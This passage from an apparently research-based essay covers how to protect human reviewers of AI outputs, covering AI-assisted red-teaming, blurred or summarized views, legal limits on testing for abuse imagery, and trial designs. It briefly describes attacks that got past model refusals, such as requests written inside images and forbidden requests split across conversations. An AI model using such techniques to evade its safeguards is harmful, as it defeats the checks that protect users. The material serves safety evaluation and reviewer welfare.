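Koebler (2026) describes a more extreme case in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a data labeller in Kenya, spent eight hours a day describing what happened in every frame of pornographic videos. He then worked a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots, exchanging sexual messages with real people and switching personas as an algorithm directed. After months of this, he had insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and sexual difficulties. He now helps lead Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health services and against strict non-disclosure agreements.

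One man's account can't separate the effect of the pornography from that of the role-play, the hours or the pay. But it suggests that exposure depends partly on how much detail employers ask for, which they can control. Labeling every frame accurately requires an unblurred video, but a worker could tell whether a video is pornographic from a few blurred frames.

Workers may also not know why they are being shown harmful material. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that moderators spent years viewing the worst content on social media without anyone telling them that the purpose was to train AI. People in that position can't give the informed consent that OpenAI's account recommends.

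### Who notices a problem and who judges it

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divided the testing of a shopping chatbot between people and AI agents. The agents suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, all of which a person could change or reject. During the test, only people read the chatbot's replies and decided whether to continue. Software then grouped the finished reports automatically, and specialists decided which findings mattered.

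After a conversation ends, one agent, the Detector, reads the transcript, flags a suspicious message and suggests a category and level of risk. The human tester then confirms or dismisses the flag. Software can help find a harmful sentence that is easy to overlook in an otherwise reasonable reply. It is harder for software to decide whether the sentence is harmful in context, so Park and colleagues leave that to the tester.

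Seventy-one students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, tried the system. Each spent 12 minutes testing the chatbot with the agents and 12 minutes without them.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attempts rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

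The students decided for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded. The agents may have helped them provoke more failures, or persuaded them to count more replies as failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved the agents.

Students seem to have left much of the judging to the software. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students' category matched its suggestion in 96% of those. But they counted only 51 attempts as successes, so on at least 224 flagged attempts they did not conclude that the attack had worked. They may have left the suggested category in place without agreeing that the chatbot had failed. A review tool should therefore include a separate question for the verdict rather than count an unchanged form as agreement.

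Letting reviewers open only the messages the Detector flagged would not have shielded them from much, because it flagged 89% of attempts. The students had also read every reply before the Detector ran, and a shopping chatbot rarely produces anything traumatic. Park and colleagues did not measure distress.

They also interviewed four specialists who evaluate AI systems. Some wanted to rerun a successful attack after the developers had tried to fix the model, to see whether the fix worked. This would also help red-teamers, since software can replay a recorded attack without anyone playing the role again.

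### What evidence each kind of output requires

No published experiment appears to have compared shields across different kinds of AI output, so the table is inferred from tests of filters, rewording and summaries on other material.

| Output | Evidence the verdict needs | What a shielded view can keep | What it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic image | What it shows, how realistic it is, whether the person is real | The general scene, in greyscale or under a mild blur | Age, identity and realism, under a heavy blur or in a cartoon version |
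| Abusive or sexual text | The exact words, the target, what the model added to the request | The topic and target, in a summary | Slurs and differences in severity, in milder wording |
| Conversation with a distressed user | Signs of danger, their order, the model's reply to each | The main events, in a structured summary with quotations | Tone, and help that the model failed to offer |
| Hazardous instructions | Whether they are correct, complete and hard to find elsewhere | The subject, and whether the model refused | The technical details that make them dangerous |

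The prompt often helps a reviewer judge a blurred graphic image. If a tester asked for a gory picture and the blurred result is plainly gory, the model has failed, and nobody needs to see the image unblurred. Legal questions require more detail. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intimate image of an adult counts as non-consensual only if it shows a real, identifiable person. Investigators may identify someone from a tattoo or a mark on the skin, which even a moderate blur could erase.

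Pictures can also contain the attack. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused illegal requests in the text but often complied when the team wrote the same requests on the image. A reviewer who saw that image blurred would miss the cause of the failure. A tool could blur only the pictures a model produces, or transcribe any writing in the pictures the model receives.

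A reviewer of abusive text has to compare the request with the answer, because a user might ask for gentle teasing and get something vicious. Software that rewords both could make them look alike, since rewording tends to shrink differences in hostility. If it reworded only the answer, the answer would still look too mild. A severity score calculated from the original answer would help, although the reviewer would then depend on that score. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models work well as judges of simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, so using them for triage could spare people most of the obvious cases.

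### Conversations with a distressed user

Microsoft's team has tested how chatbots respond to someone who is grieving, wants mental health advice or talks of self-harm. It is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible harms to the user by severity.

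A failure in these conversations may be something the model didn't say. Suppose a user mentions early on that they have stopped sleeping and see no way forward. Thirty messages later, they ask for help with a goodbye letter to their friends, and the model writes one. A summary might read "The model helped the user write a letter", which is accurate but omits the user's earlier message and the fact that the letter was a goodbye. The tests on clinical notes found that software is also poor at detecting omissions, so a second model may not notice that the chatbot never asked whether the user was safe.

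A better shielded view would quote the user's most worrying statements and give the model's reply to each in full. It could summarize the rest, because the reviewer is judging the model's conduct and doesn't need every painful detail of the user's story. The software might still miss an indirect worrying statement, like the request for a letter.

Rewording a model's outputs to protect reviewers is a poor choice. Bullwinkel and colleagues include "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" among the questions that only people can answer, and rewording an output can change the answer. For example, a reply can contain the right advice and still sound cold or dismissive, and a neutral paraphrase would hide that.

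Companies also monitor conversations with real users. Those that run a model as an online service can detect malicious prompts and block illegal outputs, according to Mai and colleagues, but developers who release a model for download cannot see how people use it. Some misuse may be visible only across several conversations, for instance when someone splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. Reviewers could spot such a pattern more easily by comparing short summaries than by reading one full transcript, and they would see less of users' private lives. But if a summary omits an odd technical detail that seems unimportant, reviewers could miss the link between the parts.

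### Images that testers may not create

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that prompting a model for child sexual abuse images is illegal in the United States, even to test its safeguards. Developers say they either test a harmless substitute or avoid testing. The Internet Watch Foundation, which handles reports of such material, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

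Kale and colleagues used harmless substitutes to study whether an image model can combine two things it has only seen separately, as it might combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. They trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still produce pictures of blond people in glasses. Nobody had to view anything upsetting, but an experiment like this can't show whether a particular product's safeguards would stop a real attempt.

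*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to assess, without generating any images, whether someone has specialized an image model for abuse material. Reviewers are therefore not exposed to any harmful images. The researchers tested the method on legal substitutes for abuse material. It is less suited to finding out what a determined user could get from a general-purpose model.

In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorized testers a defence when they check whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The section also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, gives the example of possessing a specialized image generator to find out what it can do. Ministers have had this power since 29 June 2026, but Mai and colleagues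 reported in November that the scheme was not yet operating. They found no equivalent in the United States.

Once the scheme starts, some people in Britain may have to judge images that testers could not previously create. Ministers can attach conditions to each authorization. They could use these to limit how many images a person sees or to require software to check the results first, though section 111 doesn't mention testers' wellbeing.

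Shielding reviewers would make some legal judgments harder. In England and Wales, one law applies to images that look like photographs and another to drawings and other unrealistic images, so a cartoon filter would hide which law applies. American law on fully synthetic images depends partly on whether the work is obscene by community standards and lacks serious value. Mai and colleagues describe this as a judgment about context, which no one can make from the image alone.

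### Hazardous instructions and divided access

The reason to hide technical instructions for causing serious damage is to keep them from people who could use or leak them, even though they may not upset the reader. But a correct verdict may depend on those details. A reviewer without training in the field can't tell whether a wrong or missing step makes an alarming answer useless, or whether a dull answer supplies the one piece of knowledge that a capable person lacked.

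Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models are less reliable judges of outputs about medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their team at Microsoft has repeatedly asked outside specialists to assess answers it could not assess itself. Some tests may be unnecessary for small models, which are likely to have only rudimentary knowledge of these subjects.

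Divided access means that some reviewers see more of a model's output than others. Most reviewers might see only the general subject, whether the model refused, and whether the answer was an overview or a set of steps. A few specialists with clearance would read the full text. This reduces the number of people who learn anything dangerous, and the other reviewers don't have to make judgments they aren't qualified to make.

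The rules on child sexual abuse material are a working example. Kale and colleagues summarize who may do what, mainly under American law.

| | View the material | Use its digital fingerprints | Train software on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

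This division limits exposure, but the people allowed to test what a model can generate may be unable to do it. Police have permission but may lack the money or expertise, while developers have the expertise but not the permission. A laboratory that restricts hazardous text to a few people could create the same problem if it chose them for their clearance rather than their knowledge of the subject.

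If software forwards only the answers it rates as accurate, its weakness in these subjects will keep some accurate answers from the specialists. It would be safer to select answers by subject and also forward an audit sample of the rest.

The specialists' reports can also be dangerous, because an explanation of why a set of instructions would fail also shows how to correct them. A specialist could instead return a grade, such as "no meaningful help" or "serious help", and keep the reasons in the restricted system. Colleagues without access to that system could not check the grade, so a second cleared specialist would have to judge some of the same answers independently.

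## Combining the tools in one review process and testing it

A team that reviews AI outputs can combine these tools so that reviewers open disturbing material only when it could change their decision. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole process. Experiments support some of the steps, though often in other fields such as medical imaging, and the other steps are based on reasoning alone.

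### One queue, step by step

The process below is for material that upsets reviewers, such as graphic images and abusive text. It doesn't suit hazardous instructions, which only specialists with clearance should open.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The screen names the type of material, such as "graphic violence, image" | Reasoning; experiments found no emotional benefit |
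| Shielded view | The reviewer sees the prompt and a milder version of the output | Experiments, with mixed results for wellbeing |
| First judgment | The reviewer records a verdict and any remaining doubt | Experiments in medical imaging, with mixed results |
| Reveal | The reviewer opens the smallest part that could settle the doubt | Experiments on clear-cut images; reasoning for when to open |
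| AI's opinion | Software that processed the original shows its verdict | The same imaging experiments |
| Second reviewer | Another person judges severe or disputed items independently | Studies of breast screening |
| Audit | People judge a random sample from the originals | Sampling theory |

Suppose an image model must not produce realistic pictures of serious injuries, and a tester has asked it for a picture of a street fight. The reviewer sees a mildly blurred greyscale picture of a man with a large wound, but can't tell whether it looks like a photograph or a drawing. The reviewer uncovers the man's shoes, leaving the wound blurred, sees that the picture looks like a photograph, and records a violation. Because the software's verdict is "no violation", the item goes to a second reviewer.

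The warning is the step with the weakest support. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* combined the available studies and found that warnings did not change how people felt about negative material, but did make them feel worse while they waited for it. However, one participant in the *HateBuffer* experiment wanted time to prepare before opening a comment. A better reason to warn reviewers is that a warning lets them skip an item or leave it until after a break.

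A warning also shows the reviewer why the software flagged the item, which could sway the first judgment. The team can limit this influence by naming the type of material without a score or a verdict. Audit items that the software rated harmless need a category too, or reviewers will recognize them immediately.

Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, argue that filters must be optional, and that reviewers won't use them if they are slow or clumsy. But most people in Lewitzka and colleagues' second experiment chose the originals, so a filter that is off by default may protect few reviewers. Moderation API, a company that sells review software, lets administrators set a default blur that each reviewer can change. Reviewers change it on a separate page with harmless previews, because the company expects them to be tempted to turn protection down mid-shift. If nobody has chosen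 a setting, the software shows everything unfiltered, so a team handling severe material should make sure the default view is shielded.

### Human judgment before the AI's opinion

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the order of human and AI judgments matters, using 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion alongside each image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it. The accuracy figures below cover only the abnormalities that the researchers expected radiologists to disagree about least.

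| | AI's opinion shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an abnormality that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

Radiologists who judged first seem to have resisted some of the AI's mistakes but also ignored some of its correct advice. The accuracy differences are small, and the experiment had too few participants to measure them reliably. Judging first took no extra time on average, although individual speeds varied widely.

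Those radiologists changed their diagnosis in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion after a disagreement. An AI opinion shown after the reviewer has made a judgment may therefore have little effect if the reviewer decides how to respond to it. The software should send disagreements to a second reviewer automatically.

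Other evidence suggests that judging first doesn't always protect people from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's recommendation almost as much weight as their own earlier assessment, and its influence grew under time pressure. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who consulted an AI agent after forming their own hypotheses agreed with it more than the six physicians who worked with it throughout. However, three of those six were still in training, so the difference may be due to experience rather than to when they used the AI.

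Recording the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's verdict also keeps that judgment as an independent check on the software. If reviewers see the verdict first, the team can't tell human mistakes from the software's.

### The second reviewer

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, that added an AI system as a third reader. The radiologists did not see its results. Mammograms with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this did better than conventional double reading. A review team could use the same arrangement and take a second look at items that the first reviewer passed but the AI scored highly.

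However, two readers can easily overlook the same faint sign. The same paper cites data from Germany's screening programme, which detected only about 70% of cancers despite double reading. Two reviewers who look at the same blurred picture will also lack the same details, so the second should work from the original, or at least uncover what the first left hidden. Because this exposes another person to the worst material, the team should reserve it for severe and disputed items.

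### When to open the original

Opening the original is worthwhile if the expected reduction in errors outweighs the harm of seeing it:

(error risk with the shielded view − error risk with the original) × cost of an error > cost of exposure

Suppose a reviewer has a 15% risk of error with a blurred picture and a 5% risk with the original. An error does 100 units of harm, and seeing the original does 4. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio between the two harms matters. Opening the picture prevents (0.15 − 0.05) × 100 = 10 units of harm on average, which is more than 4, so the reviewer should open it. With these values, opening is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of error by more than four percentage points.

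The same calculation applies to opening only part of an item. If reading the caption lowered the risk from 15% to 7% and added 1 unit of burden, the net gain would be 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 10 − 4 = 6 for opening the whole picture. The reviewer should stop after reading the caption, because opening the rest would save another 2 units but add 3 units of burden.

Nobody can do this calculation for every item. The team can instead use audits to estimate the error risks for each category and filter, then have reviewers ask whether anything still hidden could change the verdict. If nothing could, opening the item has no value. A missed threat usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the team should weight the two kinds of error separately.

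The question can fail because reviewers may not realize that the shield is hiding something important, such as the slurs in the *HateBuffer* experiment. Where hidden details often change the verdict, reviewers should be told to open the relevant part every time. Without an instruction, people's habits vary widely. Half of the interviewed participants who could uncover the original words said they often did, out of a sense of responsibility. Another participant did so only twice in 100 comments and often skipped those that seemed offensive.

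### Who sets the costs

An employer that sets the weights for both errors and exposure can justify almost any exposure by giving it a low weight. It would be fairer for policy staff to set the weight for errors and for reviewers to set the weight for exposure with a clinician's advice. Each reviewer could then raise the exposure weight for material they find especially hard, but nobody else could lower it for them.

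Some people would object to the calculation itself, because the reviewer suffers the harm while users and the company benefit. If an error were weighted at 10,000 units instead of 100, reviewers following the rule would open nearly everything, however traumatic. Reviewers who depend on the wage are also not entirely free to refuse.

This is a good reason not to use the rule alone. But a manager who chooses a fixed blur or a time target is making the same trade-off without putting numbers on it. Radiation protection offers a better model. Employers have to keep each worker's dose as low as reasonably achievable and below a fixed limit. A review team could likewise apply the rule only within a daily exposure cap, and let reviewers decline any item without giving a reason.

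Exposure probably also does more harm as it accumulates. If the harm rose from 4 units in the morning to 12 after a run of violent pictures, a reviewer following the rule would leave an item closed that they would have opened in the morning. The reviewer should then take a break or pass the item to a colleague, because deciding from the blurred version would make accuracy depend on the time of day. Mihalache and Szostak suggest that emotionally taxing work may call for breaks of 20 minutes or more.

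### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A non-significant difference can mean that a shield is harmless or that the experiment was too small to detect harm. In *HateBuffer*, for example, the catch rate was lower with covered targets, but not significantly so. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 27 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so the result can't support a claim that covering the targets preserved accuracy. Das and colleagues made a similar unsupported inference when they concluded that their reveal controls reduced emotional impact "without sacrificing" accuracy.

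The mistake is common in medicine too. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test.

One suitable test is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than an acceptable amount. Axelsson (2025) explains how it works in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. Researchers decide in advance on the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. After the experiment, they calculate a confidence interval for the true loss. They can conclude that the new method is non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below the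 margin. Even a measured loss of zero is not enough if part of the interval lies above it.

A breast screening trial shows the difference between the two tests. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening in which AI helped radiologists and determined whether one or two read each mammogram. They counted interval cancers, which a screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next one, and were willing to accept up to 20% more of these with AI.

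There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported screening passed because the interval's upper end was below the limit of 1.20. It would have failed if the upper end had been 1.25, although a test for a difference would have been non-significant in both cases. A shield could be tested the same way, but this trial is not evidence that shields are safe, because the radiologists saw unaltered images.

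### How many judgments a test needs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives the standard formula. If the shield truly makes no difference, the number of harmful items that each group must judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the catch rate and d is the allowed loss. The value 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the chance of passing a shield whose true loss is exactly d. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of passing a shield that causes no loss.

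| Catch rate with originals | Allowed loss of 2 points | Allowed loss of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 3,530 | about 565 |
| 70% | about 8,240 | about 1,320 |

The second row matters because reviewers probably catch fewer borderline items than obvious ones. To choose between the columns, the team has to decide how many extra misses it can accept. Out of 1,000 harmful outputs, a loss of two points means 20 more misses, and a loss of five points means 50.

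The formula treats every judgment as independent, but one careless reviewer can miss many items. If each reviewer judges m harmful items, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. With 100 items each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The 3,530 judgments become about 21,000, from 210 reviewers in each group, and the 565 become about 3,360, from 34 reviewers. In *HateBuffer*'s control group, where most people had never moderated, the spread of catch rates implies a ρ of about 0.3. That would multiply the original numbers by about 30.

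A crossover design avoids most of this increase. Each reviewer judges some items shielded and others in their original form, so a careless reviewer lowers the catch rate in both formats. If 36 reviewers each judged 100 harmful items in each format, the resulting 3,600 judgments per format should be roughly enough for the two-point margin at a 90% catch rate, unless the shield affects some reviewers much more than others. If 24% of the items were harmful, as after triage in the earlier example, each reviewer would need about two days.

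The false alarm rate needs its own margin, because reviewers could keep their catch rate up by flagging more of everything. If they normally flag 5% of harmless items, ruling out a rise of two percentage points takes about 1,860 harmless items per format.

### A trial with professional reviewers

A full trial could start with this crossover test of accuracy, and test the effect on health only if the process passes. The participants should be professional reviewers who know the rules. The test items should be mainly borderline outputs from AI models, mixed into the normal queue. Before the test, experienced reviewers would independently judge the original items without seeing the AI's verdict, then agree on the correct answers. The researchers would then randomly choose which reviewers see each item shielded.

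The test should weight errors by severity. If missing a credible threat counts ten times as much as missing a mild insult, a shield that hides threats can't pass by doing well on insults. The researchers should set these weights and the margins before they see any results.

Each new method should always be compared with the originals. Axelsson warns that standards can slip when each new method only has to match the last one. If reviewers score two points lower with a new blur than with the originals, and another two points lower with its replacement, each method might pass its own test, but reviewers would have lost four points in total.

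A shield will also pass a non-inferiority test easily if reviewers barely use it, as when most of them open every original. The researchers therefore need to log how often reviewers open items. Axelsson describes two analyses that trials can combine. One includes everyone in the group they were assigned to, which keeps the benefit of randomization. The other includes only people who used the method as intended. Here, those would be the reviewers who left most items shielded, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as being more easily distressed.

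The health stage would randomly assign reviewers to the new process or their usual tools for at least six months. Both groups would have the same pay, support and hours. Here the new process has to leave reviewers healthier than the usual tools do, since a shield with no health benefit isn't worth even a small loss of accuracy. Axelsson cites a review that put the smallest difference patients consider important at about 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations on typical questionnaires. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes between 63 and 251 reviewers per group, plus extra for dropouts.

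Reviewers would fill in distress questionnaires before the trial and every month during it. For one week each month, they would also keep a diary of intrusions and rate how distressing each was. Gauthier and colleagues measured physical symptoms and substance use as well as depression and PTSD, and the trial could do the same. At the end, clinicians who don't know which group each person was in should interview everyone, including those who have left the job. Both groups should then judge the same unshielded items, to test the longer-term effect on their judgment. The comparison group could switch to the new process afterwards.

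### Time quotas and reveal logs

A time quota gives reviewers a personal reason to leave an item closed. In the earlier example, opening the picture had a benefit of 10 units and a downside of 4. If the lost time put the reviewer at risk of missing a target, and that risk felt like another 7 units, the downside would be 11, and the reviewer would leave the picture closed even though the team would want it open. Time pressure also made the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* rely more on the AI, so a strict quota could weaken two steps of the process.

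Time targets based on reviewing original material would be unfair, since people took about 40% longer with *HateBuffer*'s full system. A team could pause the timer while a reviewer has an item open, and set targets for the whole team only after measuring how long the new process takes.

The logs that a trial needs could easily be used for surveillance. Das and colleagues recorded every click, every mouse movement, and the time spent on each task. A manager could use such data to mark down one reviewer for opening too many items and another for opening too few. Reviewers who expected this would change their behavior, so the logs would no longer show when people really need to see the original. They might also stop reporting distress honestly if their answers could affect their jobs.

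Supervisors should therefore see only totals for each category and filter, without names. Reviewers could see their own figures, and the trial's researchers could hold the individual records for a fixed period under an agreement that bars their use in performance reviews. Appeals need a record of what the reviewer saw, but the team can attach that record to the item and store the reviewer's name separately.

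### Who is responsible for what

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for dividing such duties. It defines human oversight as deliberate work by people who monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and divides that work into three layers. The researchers tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The table adapts the framework to the review of AI outputs.

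| Layer | Who | Main duties | Powers they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | First and second reviewers | Judge items and pass on doubtful ones | Open hidden parts, decline items |
| Systemic | The team that runs the tools | Study audits, adjust filters and cut-offs | Withdraw a shield that causes errors |
| Compliance | Staff who don't answer for output targets | Check exposure caps, access to logs and legal permissions | Suspend a queue |

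According to Gaube and colleagues, people can oversee a system only if they have the right information and can act on it. A fixed blur deprives reviewers of the right information, and a quota that leaves no time to open items keeps them from acting on it. The obstacles the researchers list include productivity targets that reward people for quickly accepting AI outputs.

Adding people can also blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each rely on the other. The same could happen with two reviewers, so the process needs a named person to make the final decision when they disagree. The second reviewer should not see the first verdict, because it is easy to approve a colleague's decision without really checking it.

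Gaube and colleagues also warn that organizations can scapegoat individual overseers for failures in a system's design. A reviewer who misses a weapon hidden by a compulsory blur has not been careless. The tool team should use the record of what was on the screen to change the blur, and the organization should use it to protect the reviewer from blame.
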